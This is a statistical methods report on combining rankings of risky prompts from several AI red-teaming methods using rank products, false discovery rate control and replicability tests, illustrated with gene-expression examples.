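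RankProd then adopted these bounds. Earlier versions estimated p-values by shuffling the lists, which is least reliable for the smallest p-values. Del Carratore, Jankevics and colleagues report in *RankProd 2.0* that the change made a typical analysis of 1,000 items and ten lists about 500 times faster.

The table compares the p-values in three cases. The first two are illustrations calculated for this report, and the third is the top gene from the ageing data.

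| Case | Exact | Gamma | Lower bound | Geometric mean | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, ranks 1, 2, 2 | 0.013 | 0.087 | 0.0078 | 0.0122 | 0.0189 |
| 200 requests, ranks 5, 5, 5 | 0.00024 | 0.0011 | 0.00020 | 0.00026 | 0.00035 |
| 9,047 genes, four lists, product 9,282 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The middle row shows a pool of 200 requests, a size a red team might really have. Dividing a threshold of 0.05 by 200 gives 0.00025. A request that all three methods rank fifth just passes this stricter threshold on its exact p-value, but it would fail under the gamma formula or even the geometric mean. Neither approximation is needed at this scale, because 200 requests and three lists allow only 8 million triples, which a laptop can count in seconds.

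In an example from RankProd's manual, the geometric mean errs in the other direction. One of the 500 plant genes, measured in three repeats, has a rank product of 1.587, so the product of its ranks is 4. The same 13 triples of ranks have a product of 4 or less in any list with at least four items, so the exact p-value is 13/500³, or 1.04 × 10⁻⁷. The manual gives 9.7 × 10⁻⁸, about 6% too low. An error that small would rarely matter, but a team that wants protection against false positives should use the exact count or the upper bound.

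Even an exact count is correct only if every whole-number rank from 1 to N is equally likely. Averaging tied ranks breaks that condition. If a method succeeds on 60 requests at the first attempt, all 60 get a rank of 30.5, and no request can have rank 1 in that list. Breaking the ties at random restores the condition.

### Which end gets rank 1?

A rank product's result depends on whether rank 1 goes to the riskiest prompt or the safest. For a plain average of ranks, the choice would make no difference, because reversing every list would just reverse the result. Koziol (2016), in *A cautionary note on the rank product statistic*, found that the statistic is less likely to detect unusually active genes than unusually inactive ones.

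The two ends differ because of the logarithm. Caldas and Vinga (2014) point out in *Global Meta-Analysis of Transcriptomics Studies* that it dampens the differences between large ranks. Going from rank 1 to rank 2 changes the logarithm by 0.69, while going from 199 to 200 changes it by 0.005. An item that belongs at the large end of the lists is therefore hard to distinguish from other items with large ranks, and a single small rank can pull its rank product away from that end.

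The p-value of a rank product can depend on whether rank 1 means riskiest or safest. Suppose that two of three methods rank a prompt as the riskiest of ten and the third ranks it as the safest. If rank 1 means riskiest, the prompt's ranks are 1, 1 and 10, and their product is 10. Of the 1,000 possible triples, 53 have a product of 10 or less, so p = 0.053, which is borderline. If rank 1 means safest, the ranks are 10, 10 and 1, and the team has to look for unusually large products instead. The product is now 100, and 513 of the 1,000 triples have a product of 100 or more, so p = 0.513, which is unremarkable.

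Looking for large products isn't worse for every pattern of ranks. Reversing the ranks 1, 2 and 2 gives 10, 9 and 9, whose product is 810. Only seven triples have a product at least that large, so the p-value falls from 0.013 to 0.007. Looking for large products favours prompts that every method rates as risky and heavily penalises prompts that even one method misses. Red-teamers often miss failures that others find, which is a good reason to give rank 1 to the riskiest prompt and look for small products.

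A developer may also want to know which prompts the target handles most safely, perhaps to check that a repair hasn't made it refuse them. This requires ranking the prompts again in the opposite direction and merging those rankings, rather than reading the bottom of the first merged list. Hong and colleagues do the same for genes in RankProd, producing one list of genes whose expression rose and another of those whose expression fell.

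## How does the permutation step estimate false positives?

An exact p-value describes a single prompt chosen in advance, but a reviewer with a merged list wants to know how many of the top entries to expect if every method had ranked the prompts at random. Breitling and colleagues estimated this in 2004 by shuffling the lists. Their estimate, the pfp (percentage of false positives), still appears beside each entry in RankProd's output.

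### Shuffling the lists

The original procedure has six steps:

1. Calculate the rank product of each of the N prompts, and sort the prompts from the smallest rank product to the largest.
2. Shuffle each of the K rank lists separately, so that every prompt gets K random ranks.
3. Calculate all N rank products again from the shuffled ranks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. For each prompt, count the shuffled rank products that are no larger than its real one, and divide by B. This is the number of entries expected by chance.
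6. Divide that number by the prompt's position in the sorted list. The result is the pfp.

In the earlier example, three methods ranked ten prompts, and one prompt had ranks of 1, 2 and 2, for a product of 4. On average, 0.13 prompts would have a product of 4 or less by chance. If this prompt comes first in the merged list, its pfp is 0.13 divided by 1, or 0.13. The table adds two more prompts as an illustration, using exact counts instead of shuffles.

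| Position | Ranks | Product | Expected by chance | pfp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 12 | 0.68 | 0.227 |

If a tester shuffled the lists 1,000 times, about 130 of the 10,000 shuffled products would be 4 or less, give or take about 11. The estimated pfp of the first entry would therefore usually fall between 0.11 and 0.15.

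An entry's pfp describes the whole list down to that entry. Extending the list from two prompts to three raises the number expected by chance from 0.25 to 0.68, so the third prompt is much more likely to be a false positive than its pfp of 0.227 suggests.

### The same quotient as Benjamini–Hochberg

The expected number of chance entries is N times the p-value, so

pfp = N × p / position

Hong and colleagues apply this formula to plant data in RankProd's manual, listing the genes, out of 500, that responded most consistently to a plant hormone. The first gene has a p-value of 9.749 × 10⁻⁸, and multiplying by 500 and dividing by 1 gives 4.87 × 10⁻⁵, the pfp in the table. The second gene has a pfp of 5.21 × 10⁻⁴ and the third 3.84 × 10⁻⁴. The pfp falls between the second and third genes because the p-value rises by only about 11%, while the divisor rises from 2 to 3.

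Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure uses the same quotient. Its condition for the k-th p-value, p ≤ kq/N, is equivalent to N × p / k ≤ q, where q is the tolerated false discovery rate (FDR). The procedure therefore flags every entry down to the last one whose pfp is at most q. *Multiple testing* (2026) classes it as a step-up method.

This matters when the pfp goes down and then up. With q at 0.125, Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first two prompts in the table. A team that checked each entry's own pfp against 0.125 would keep the second prompt and drop the first, which makes no sense because the first has the smaller rank product. The usual fix is to replace each pfp with the smallest pfp at that position or further down the list. The first prompt's pfp then becomes 0.125, and the second plant gene's becomes 3.84 × 10⁻⁴.

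The pfp can also exceed 1. To check that two laboratories' measurements agreed, Hong and colleagues searched for genes whose activity rose in one and fell in the other. They used the rank sum, which averages an item's ranks instead of multiplying them, and calculated its pfp in the same way. In one direction, the best gene had a p-value of 0.01024. About five of the 500 genes would be expected to have a p-value that low by chance, but only one did, so its pfp was 5.118.

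An FDR can't be above 1 because it is an average of proportions. Del Carratore, Jankevics and colleagues (2025) note in *Rank Product method for identifying differentially expressed genes with application in meta-analysis* that the pfp can be larger than 1, so they describe it as equivalent to the FDR only "in theory". A pfp near or above 1 means that chance alone would produce a list about as long or longer.

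A very small pfp doesn't guarantee that every item on the list is correct either. Hong and colleagues give an example with twenty apples, ten of which had known compounds added. These compounds account for five of the chemical signals in the data. A rank-sum analysis selected five signals, all with a pfp below 0.003, but only four were among the five it should have found. Only about 0.014 chance entries were expected in the selection, so chance was unlikely to produce a false one. The incorrect signal appeared at almost the same point in the chemical separation as two of the correct ones, so it may be a by-product of an added compound. If so, its high ranks weren't due to chance, but it still wasn't one of the signals the analysis was meant to find. Similarly, a harmless prompt would be selected with a small pfp if every method ranked it highly for the same irrelevant reason.

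### Why the shuffles can't detect dependence

A list of 200 requests without ties always contains the ranks 1 to 200, and a thorough shuffle makes every order equally likely, regardless of the original order. The distribution of the shuffled rank products therefore depends only on the number of items, N, and the number of lists, K. Two teams with three lists of 200 requests each would get the same distribution, apart from random noise, even if they used different red-teamers, targets and judges.

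Heskes and colleagues' formula divides the count G_K(x) by N^K to get the p-value. The observed lists supply only x, the product of an item's ranks, so RankProd's developers could replace the shuffles with a numerical calculation without losing information. The software still accepts a setting for the number of permutations so that old scripts run, but changing it has no effect.

In an ordinary permutation test comparing treated and untreated samples, a biologist shuffles the labels "treated" and "untreated" and recalculates the test statistic from the real measurements, so the resulting distribution depends on those measurements. In a rank product analysis it does not, because converting scores to ranks keeps only their order, and shuffling the ranks removes that order.

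Shuffling each list separately also removes any connection between the lists. Suppose all 200 requests are harmless, one method ranks them at random, and the other two methods copy its list. The top request then has ranks of 1, 1 and 1, the next has ranks of 2, 2 and 2, and so on. The top request's pfp is 200/200³, or 0.000025. At a tolerance of 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg would flag the first nine requests, all of them false discoveries. More shuffles wouldn't help, because they would only estimate the same 0.000025 more precisely.

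Shuffling all three lists the same way would preserve the connection between them, but it would only assign the same 200 rank products to different requests. The result could not show what chance produces. Ranks alone can't separate agreement about real failures from agreement with some other cause.

Shuffling is still useful when tied items share an average rank, because the exact formula no longer applies. Shuffling the actual lists keeps the tied values and so gives the right distribution, which depends on the pattern of ties as well as on N and K. Shuffling still relies on the assumption that the lists are independent.

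### How many shuffles are enough?

Heskes and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a p-value of size p needs more than 1/p shuffled values to show up at all, and about 100/p for an accurate estimate. With 100/p, about 100 shuffled values are expected at or below the observed one, and the estimate is typically off by about 10%.

Each shuffle of N items produces N random values. If three methods all rank a request fifth out of 200, its exact p-value is 0.00024, and about 2,100 shuffles would satisfy the rule. A laptop can run these quickly. The first plant gene would need about two million shuffles. In larger gene studies, Heskes and colleagues put the practical limit at around 10¹³ random values, which makes p-values below about 10⁻¹¹ hard to estimate.

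The 2010 edition of Hong and colleagues' manual shows the effect of using too few shuffles. RankProd then shuffled 100 times by default, which gave 50,000 random values for 500 genes. The top five genes had a p-value of 0 and a pfp of 0.0000. The current edition, which also pairs the samples differently, gives the same five genes p-values between 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. Even at the largest of those p-values, an average of only about 0.27 of the 50,000 random values would be at least as extreme as the observed one, so the zeros meant only that 100 shuffles were too few to tell the five genes apart.

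A permutation p-value of zero is wrong in principle too. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, start from a case in which the null hypothesis is true and a computer simulates m random values of the test statistic. The observed value is then one of m + 1 values that are equally likely to be the most extreme. It beats all m of the others with probability 1/(m + 1), and reporting that event as p = 0 claims far more than the simulation can support. If b of the random values are at least as extreme as the observed one, the valid p-value is

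(b + 1)/(m + 1)

The more obvious estimate, b/m, is correct on average but produces too many false positives. With 20 random values, a true null hypothesis has a 2/21 chance, or 9.5%, of getting an estimate of 0.05 or less.

The error is worse with many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe an analysis of 30,000 genes in which each gene gets its own 1,000 permutations. Even if no gene really differs between the groups, about 30 will have an estimated p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple testing can remove them, because multiplying zero by a correction factor still gives zero.

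The rank product is less prone to this problem because it pools the shuffled values of all N items, which makes sense only if every harmless prompt is equally likely to receive any rank. In a pool of harmless prompts, the expected number of zeros is roughly 1/B, or 0.01 with 100 shuffles, but a zero is still misleading when it occurs. With the correction, the top five plant genes in the 2010 table would each have had a p-value of about 0.00002, and the pfp would have been 0.01 for the first gene and 0.002 for the fifth.

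### When the estimate becomes a guarantee

If a team chooses q before seeing the results and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the exact p-values, it may be able to claim an FDR of at most q, depending on how the p-values of different prompts are related.

For independent p-values, the FDR is at most q times the share of prompts that are harmless. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the same limit holds under a form of positive dependence, where, roughly, a higher p-value for one harmless prompt tends to go with higher p-values for the others. Without any assumption about dependence, the limit is multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For 200 prompts, this factor is 5.88, so a nominal 5% FDR could be as high as 29%. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) summarises all three results.

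Rank products aren't independent across prompts, because two prompts can't hold the same rank in a list. If ranks were independent, two particular prompts would both be in the top five of a randomly ordered list of 200 with probability 0.000625. The actual probability is 5/200 × 4/199, or about 0.0005, because once one prompt is in the top five, only four places are left for the other.

*Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2022) provides the results for this case. A set of quantities is negatively associated if any increasing function of some of them has zero or negative covariance with any increasing function of the others. A random permutation of fixed numbers has this property. Adding independent sets that have the property, element by element, preserves it, and so does applying an increasing function to each quantity. The rank-product p-values are therefore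 negatively associated when all the prompts are harmless and the lists are independent, because the logarithms of the ranks in each list are a random permutation of fixed numbers and each prompt's p-value rises with the sum of its logarithms over the lists.

Negative association implies the weaker condition that the error bounds use. *Anchored multiple testing* (2026) states that, for any group of k harmless prompts and any threshold t, the probability that all k p-values are at most t must be no more than t^k. Negative correlation between every pair of p-values isn't enough to guarantee this.

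When every prompt in the pool is harmless, competition raises the chance of a false positive only slightly. With q at 0.05, Chi and colleagues' bound on the probability of flagging anything is about 0.056, however many prompts there are. *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) lowers this bound to 0.0515 for normally distributed test statistics with no positive correlations. Rank products aren't normally distributed, so the lower bound doesn't strictly apply to them.

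The bound is much weaker once the pool contains risky prompts. At a q of 0.05, Chi and colleagues guarantee only an FDR of at most 0.31. For pools of fewer than about 270 prompts, that bound is no better than the one that needs no assumption about dependence.

Competition among harmless prompts explains only part of that figure. Chi and colleagues allow the p-values of false null hypotheses, here the risky prompts, to depend on the others in any way. Under that assumption, the best bound they cite is still 0.20 even when the harmless prompts are fully independent of one another. In a real rank list, the risky prompts' p-values can't depend on the others so freely, because all the prompts compete for the same places. Chi and colleagues leave open whether a better bound holds when all the p-values are negatively dependent. If the lists are independent, the true FDR is probably much closer to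 0.05 than to 0.31, but nobody seems to have proved this for rank products.

Risky prompts also affect which ranks are left for harmless ones. They usually take places near the top, so harmless prompts rank worse than they do in the shuffles, and the permutation step overestimates false positives. But a method might miss 20 of the risky prompts in a pool of 200 and rank them last. The other 180 prompts then fill the first 180 places, and each harmless one is up to 11% more likely to reach that method's top five than it is in the shuffles.

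A team that wants a guarantee can divide q by the worst-case factor. With 200 requests, it would run Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.0085 to guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 0.05. If only one request stood out, three methods would each have to rank it about third, rather than about fifth without the correction. Chi and colleagues say they have rarely seen anyone use this correction, because it loses so many real discoveries.

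Even a valid guarantee applies only to the average over many hypothetical lists. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated data sets of 10,000 tests each, with 90% true null hypotheses and q at 0.1, which made the expected share of false discoveries 9%. When the tests had typical correlations of about 0.1, the average share was still 9%, but the share's standard deviation across data sets was about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 when the tests were independent. In a pool with many near-duplicate prompts, the average could likewise be close to the stated rate while individual lists are far from it.

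Correlation can also raise the average. Lei (2026) proved in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that the average can exceed any fixed multiple of q when the test statistics are normal and correlated. But such results rely on carefully constructed examples, in which the excess grows very slowly as q shrinks.

All these results concern dependence between *prompts*. They assume that each harmless prompt, taken alone, has a p-value of 0.05 or less no more than 5% of the time, and likewise for every other threshold. Dependence between *methods* breaks that assumption. In the example with copied lists, a harmless prompt has a 1 in 200 chance of ranking first in all three lists, but the formula gives that result a p-value of 1 in 8 million. Even after dividing q by 5.88, which corrects for the worst possible dependence between prompts, Benjamini–Hochberg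 would still flag several of the copied prompts.

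## Does a low rank product mean that the methods agree?

A low rank product doesn't show that the methods agree. The rank product test's null hypothesis, which statisticians call the global null, is that every method ranked the prompt at random. A small p-value is therefore evidence that at least one method did not rank the prompt at random, but the others may have. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) makes the same point about comparing two algorithms on several datasets, where rejecting the global null shows only that one algorithm beats the other on at least one dataset.

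*Statistical tools for synthesizing lists of differentially expressed features in related experiments* (Blangiardo and Richardson, 2007) describes methods like Fisher's as assessing the union of several experiments rather than their intersection. The rank product is nearly the same test as Fisher's, so it also assesses the union.

### Two first places and two near the bottom

Suppose four methods rank 500 prompts. Prompt A gets ranks of 1, 1, 480 and 490, and prompt B gets 20, 25, 30 and 35. A's ranks have a product of 235,200 and B's have a product of 525,000, so A places above B, even though most people would say that the methods agree about B and disagree about A. The exact p-values are about 0.0008 for A and 0.0017 for B.

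This happens because the rank product depends on the sum of the logarithms of the ranks. Moving from 20th place to first lowers that sum by 3.0, while falling from 35th to 490th raises it by only 2.6, so two first places can make up for two places near the bottom.

RankProd's manual contains a real example. To look for genes that rose in one laboratory and fell in another, Hong and colleagues deliberately created a conflict by swapping the "treated" and "untreated" labels for the second laboratory. One gene then ranked between 1 and 4 in nine comparisons from the first laboratory and between 453 and 496, out of 500, in four comparisons from the second. Its pfp was still about 0.023, low enough for a list with a 5% tolerance. The rank product selected six genes in all, while the rank sum selected none. Hong and colleagues dismissed the six because their average changes in activity were too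 small.

*Roles of the Developmental Regulator unc-62/Homothorax in Limiting Longevity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a study of ageing in worms, filtered out inconsistent genes. Rank products from three repeats gave 185 genes at a pfp cut-off of 10%, and the researchers discarded three that were not in the top third of every repeat. Few genes failed the filter, but these were repeats of one experiment, and red-teamers differ from each other much more. A team that copies this filter should also apply it to the shuffled lists, because the original pfp describes the unfiltered list.

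In *Meta-analysis methods for combining multiple expression profiles*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2013) simulated five studies of 2,000 genes. Half of the genes changed in no study, about 200 changed in exactly one, about 200 in exactly two, and so on up to five. At a stated false discovery rate (FDR) of 5%, RankProd listed 391 genes on average, and essentially all of them had changed in at least one study. But only about 200 genes had changed in all five, so if a reader took the list to mean "changed in every study", nearly half of it, at least, would be wrong. Chang and colleagues report this error as 13%, which is too low to be a share of the list and appears to be a share of the genes that had not changed in all five studies.

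### The rank sum

Prompt A's rank sum is 972 and prompt B's is 110, which reverses their order. Hong and colleagues note that, under the global null, the sum behaves like the total from rolling K dice with N faces, so its p-values are easy to compute. The p-values are 0.46 for A and 0.00009 for B. If B came first in the merged list, its pfp would be 0.046.

However, the rank sum heavily penalizes a prompt that one method misses, so a team using it could lose many of its best prompts. Suppose three methods rank a prompt first and the fourth ranks it 490th. The rank product's p-value is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, but the rank sum's is 0.039, and about 19 of the 500 prompts would have a rank sum at least this low by chance.

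A low rank sum doesn't prove agreement either, because its p-value also assumes the global null. If one method ranks a prompt first for a good reason and the other three rank it at random, the prompt's rank sum will be 110 or less with probability 0.0017, which is still small but 18 times the p-value.

### Testing for at least u methods

A team needs a different null hypothesis to claim that several methods agree. Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller described a general test in 2008. Their partial-conjunction null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the K methods show a signal, so rejecting it supports the claim that at least u of them do. When u = 1, the partial-conjunction null is the global null.

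The test drops a prompt's u − 1 best ranks and combines the remaining K − u + 1. If fewer than u methods have a signal, at least K − u + 1 of the prompt's ranks are random. The product of its worst K − u + 1 ranks is at least as large as the product of any K − u + 1 of those random ranks. Treating the worst ranks as random therefore can't make the p-value too small, provided the lists are independent.

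For prompt B and u = 2, the test drops the 20 and combines 25, 30 and 35. Their product is 26,250. About 877,000 of the 125 million possible triples have a product that small, so p = 0.007. The table gives the p-values for every u. Its last column shows the worst rank at which a prompt would still pass Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 if all four methods gave it that rank and no other prompt stood out.

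| Claim | p-value, prompt A | p-value, prompt B | Worst shared rank that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one method has a signal | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 13th |
| At least two | 0.048 | 0.0070 | 7th |
| At least three | 0.998 | 0.025 | 3rd |
| All four | 0.98 | 0.070 | None |

*Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (Heller, 2012) shows how to turn such tests into a lower bound on the number of real signals. The team increases u until the test first fails to reject, and the bound is the last u for which it rejected. If A is a single prompt chosen in advance, the team can be 95% confident that at least two methods have a signal for it. Under the same condition, the bound for B is three. A merged list could show the bound beside each entry, which would give a reviewer far more information than the rank product alone. But the team would first have to correct the p-values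 for the size of the pool. With 500 prompts, neither A nor B would then pass even for u = 1, unless many other prompts also had small p-values.

### Why ranks can't show that every method agrees

For u = K, the test uses only the worst rank, so the p-value is that rank divided by N. *Replicability analysis in genome-wide association studies via Cartesian hidden Markov models* (Wang and Zhu, 2019) describes the two-study version of this approach, which takes the larger of the two p-values for each item and then applies Benjamini–Hochberg. This can work well with ordinary p-values, but with ranks it can never select anything.

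This is because the k prompts with the smallest worst ranks all have different ranks in the first method's list, so at least one of them has a rank of k or more there. The k-th smallest worst rank is therefore at least k, and the k-th smallest p-value is at least k/N. Benjamini–Hochberg requires that p-value to be at most kq/N, where q is the tolerated FDR, which is impossible for any q below 1. This is true even if all four methods produce the same list.

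Some prompt always tops a method's list, even if the method ranked the prompts at random. To show that all four methods have a signal, a team has to rule out chance for the weakest of the four by itself, and the ranks in one list can't do that. Each method would need evidence from outside the ranking, such as a p-value based on repeated runs of the prompt.

Wang, Gui and colleagues offer a partial solution to this in *Detecting Multiple Replicating Signals Using Adaptive Filtering Procedures*. They attribute the low power of partial-conjunction tests to the range of cases the null hypothesis covers. If two methods both rank a prompt at random, the probability that it reaches the top ten of 500 in both lists is (10/500)², or 0.0004. But the test has to use 10/500, or 0.02, because the null hypothesis also covers the case where one method has a real signal.

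Their procedure, AdaFilter, estimates how many prompts need that stricter treatment. With two methods and a cut-off at tenth place, it counts the prompts that appear in at least one top ten. If the two top tens are identical, there are ten candidates, each with a 2% chance of reaching the other top ten by luck. The estimated number of false entries is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, which is 2% of the ten prompts selected. If the top tens share only five prompts, there are 15 candidates, and the estimate is 0.3 false entries among the five selected, or 6%.

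So AdaFilter can select prompts from ranks when Benjamini–Hochberg can't, but its guarantee is weaker. For a pool of 500, the proven bound on the FDR is about 6.8 times the stated rate, and the proof assumes independent p-values, while ranks within a list are dependent. AdaFilter also needs the methods to be independent of each other. *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (Dey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) found that its FDR exceeded the stated rate in simulations with moderate to strong correlation between studies.

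The MaRR procedure also uses the worse of two ranks but makes a stronger assumption, described in *A robust and powerful method for assessing replicability of high dimensional data* (2023). Under this assumption, every reproducible item outranks every irreproducible one in both lists, and the irreproducible items' ranks are random and independent. This rules out the case where one method finds a prompt for good reason and the other misses it, which is probably the most common kind of disagreement between red-teamers.

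### Counting overlaps near the top

A simpler way to look for agreement is to count the prompts that appear near the top of several lists. *Statistical Tests for the Intersection of Independent Lists of Genes* (Natarajan, Pu and Messer, 2012) turns this into a formal test. The team chooses a depth r and a minimum number of lists n, then selects every prompt in the top r of at least n lists. Under the global null, a prompt reaches each top r with probability r/N, so the number of top-r lists it appears in follows a binomial distribution. The team can use this distribution to calculate how many prompts would be selected by chance, then estimate the FDR in the same way as the pfp.

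They applied it to an earlier search for fusion genes, which form when two genes join and can drive cancer. The original researchers had checked whether any of 300 known cancer genes appeared in the top ten of at least two out of 132 studies. Four did, but about 2.5 would be expected by chance, so the estimated FDR was 63%. One of the four, ERG, appeared in the top ten of five studies, which would almost never happen by chance. Laboratory work confirmed ERG and one other gene.

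Natarajan and colleagues stress that the team must choose r and n before looking at the results, since it could otherwise pick whichever combination looks best. Blangiardo and Richardson instead search about 100 cut-offs for the one with the highest ratio of observed to expected overlap, then shuffle one list many times to see how high the best ratio would get by chance. In a Bayesian version, they also suggest a looser rule that accepts a ratio of 2, where chance would explain about half of the overlap.

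In the 500-prompt illustration, a team that required a prompt to rank in the top 35 on all four lists would select B and reject A, and would expect only 0.012 prompts to pass by chance. If the team required a top-35 rank on at least two lists, it would select both A and B, and would expect about 13 prompts to pass by chance.

Neither count tests whether a particular number of methods have a signal, because the expected number is still calculated under the global null. Suppose one method ranks a prompt first for a good reason and the other three rank it at random. The prompt has a 20% chance of reaching at least one of the other three top 35s, compared with a 2.7% chance of reaching at least two top 35s if all four methods ranked it at random. Thirty prompts with a signal from only one method would add about six entries that falsely suggest agreement between two methods.

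Natarajan and colleagues point out that their test becomes more sensitive as the number of studies grows, while partial-conjunction tests lose power. But they assume that all the studies test the same hypothesis. Red-teamers don't quite meet this assumption, since each one tests whether its own kind of search can make the target fail.

### When one method is enough

A prompt's risk doesn't depend on how many methods found it, so a strict consensus rule can miss risky prompts. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests, Grok 4.1 Fast usually failed under X-Teaming but hardly ever under RedQueen. A team that accepted only requests on which both methods succeeded would discard almost everything X-Teaming found.

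Chang and colleagues recommend looking for a signal in "one or more" studies when a signal found in only one study is interesting in itself, as when the studies cover different tissues and some genes matter in only one. Red-teamers that search in very different ways are similar. If only a multi-turn attack can make the model fail on a request, the other methods' low rankings are weak evidence about whether the failure is real.

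Agreement between methods matters more when the main worry is that a method's judge may be wrong. A second method with a different judge gives some protection, unless both judges make the same mistake.

The choice also depends on what happens to the list. If a person will rerun and read every entry, a false one takes up a few minutes, and prompts from a single method are usually worth including. If the list goes straight into a filter or a training set, requiring at least two methods is safer. A team could also keep two lists and decide in advance how to divide its review time between them. Prompt A would go on the single-method list, or perhaps the two-method list if its p-value of 0.048 survived correction, and a reviewer would know that two of the four methods had ranked it almost last.

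## What happens to the estimate when the rank lists depend on each other?

If the lists share errors, the estimate of false positives is usually too low, especially for the entries at the top. In RankProd's manual, Hong and colleagues rule out shared errors by assuming that "the measurements are independent between replicate experiments", which they consider reasonable in biology. Heskes and colleagues include the same condition in their null hypothesis, that a gene has not changed in any of several independent experiments.

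For repeated experiments, the independence assumption is about noise. A gene that really responds to a treatment will have high readings in every repeat, which doesn't violate the assumption. But a reading that is high by chance in one repeat must not make a high reading in the next more likely. In red-teaming, the noise is whatever moves a harmless prompt up or down a method's list.

Red-teamers are more like different programs analysing the same data than repeats of one experiment. *Accuracy Evaluation of the Unified P-Value from Combining Correlated P-Values* (Alves and Yu, 2014) discusses this case. One of its examples is identifying peptides, or protein fragments, where several programs may score the same candidates against the same measurement. These programs can share protocols and information, so Alves and Yu expect the resulting p-values to be correlated.

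### Agreement about risk and agreement about error

Suppose a pool has 500 prompts, of which 50 are risky. Two methods both put the 50 risky prompts in their top 50, each in its own random order, and rank the other 450 at random. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.27, but all of it comes from the risky prompts. A harmless prompt that is 60th in one list is equally likely to be anywhere from 51st to 500th in the other. The independence assumption only needs to hold for the harmless prompts, since only they can become false discoveries, and here it does.

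Now suppose that all 500 prompts are harmless, but both methods overrate 50 of them because they contain alarming words. They put those 50 at the top and rank the rest at random. The correlation is again 0.27, and nothing in the ranks distinguishes these lists from the first pair. If four methods behaved like this, Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 would flag most of the 50 prompts, and every flagged prompt would be a false discovery.

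Shuffling each list separately removes both the agreement about real risk and the agreement about alarming words. It should remove only the first, because the lists also agree about alarming words when the prompts are harmless.

A team therefore can't check the assumption by correlating complete lists, because a high correlation may only mean that the methods work. The team would need the correlation among harmless prompts, and calculating that requires knowing which prompts are harmless.

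### From one copied list to four

In the extreme case, one method's list is an exact copy of another's. With four methods and 500 harmless prompts, the chance that a particular prompt comes first in every list depends only on how many lists are distinct.

| Lists | A named prompt is first in all four | Some prompt is first in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent | 1 in 500⁴ | 1 in 125 million |
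| Two copies, two independent | 1 in 500³ | 1 in 250,000 |
| Three copies, one independent | 1 in 500² | 1 in 500 |
| Four copies | 1 in 500 | Certain |

The rank product formula gives the result in the first row whether or not the lists depend on each other. If even one list is a copy of another, a unanimous first place is 500 times more likely than the formula implies.

Few prompts come first everywhere, so a team also needs to know what a copy does further down. A formula for large pools shows this. As in Fisher's method, let t be minus the sum of ln(r/N), here over four lists. If the lists are independent, t is the sum of four exponential quantities, and the chance that it exceeds a given value is

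e^(−t) × (1 + t + t²/2 + t³/6)

If the second list is a copy of the first, the two contribute the same exponential quantity twice. Call it x, so that t = 2x + s, where s is the total from the two independent lists. For a given s, the copied pair needs x to exceed (t − s)/2, which has probability e^(−(t − s)/2). Averaging over s, and adding the cases where s alone exceeds t, gives the true chance:

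4e^(−t/2) − (t + 3)e^(−t)

For large t, the first term dominates. It shrinks with e^(−t/2) instead of e^(−t), because one low rank now counts twice.

| t | Assumed chance | True chance with one copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.75 | 0.050 | 0.078 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 0.00021 | 0.0022 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.0000032 | 0.00018 | 57 |

With 500 prompts and a tolerated false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.05, a prompt that stands out alone needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, and at that level the assumed chance is too small by a factor of more than ten. The error is modest at the usual 5% level and reverses near the middle of the distribution, where at t = 4 the assumed chance is 43% and the true one is 41%. A plot of all the p-values might therefore look healthy despite the large error at the smallest ones.

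Large-pool formulas are inexact for finite lists, so these figures use exact counts for 500 prompts. If all four methods rank a prompt 13th, the stated p-value is about 0.000084. If one list is a copy of another, the true probability of a rank product that low is about 0.00145, which is 17 times as high. For a product of 128 or less, which corresponds to a t of about 20, the true probability is 83 times the stated p-value. The copied list therefore makes the stated p-values in this pool too small by a larger factor than the large-pool formula suggests.

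In a pool of 500 harmless prompts, the stated number of chance entries at the 13th-place cut-off is 0.04, but the true expected number is about 0.7. Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 would flag at least one prompt more than half the time. Any flagged prompt would be a false discovery, so the true FDR is also above 50%.

The copied method's ranks count twice, so the prompt it happens to rank first starts with two first places. That prompt passes if the product of its ranks from the other two methods is at most 28,561, for example if both rank it 169th. Two random ranks have a product that low 36% of the time.

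### Partial correlation

Exact copies are a simplification, since two red-teamers usually share some errors and not others. The variance of t gives a rough measure of the effect. In a large pool, each list contributes a quantity with mean 1 and variance 1. Correlation between lists leaves the mean of t at K but changes its variance to

K + 2 × (the sum of the correlations between all pairs of lists)

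The correlations here are between the logarithms of the ranks of harmless prompts. If every pair of lists has the same correlation ρ, the variance of a prompt's total is K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]. For four lists, the variance is 4 if they are independent, 6 if one is a copy of another but they are otherwise independent, and 16 if all four are identical. A larger variance makes very high totals more common, so more harmless prompts reach the final list. Very low totals also become more common, but no one notices them.

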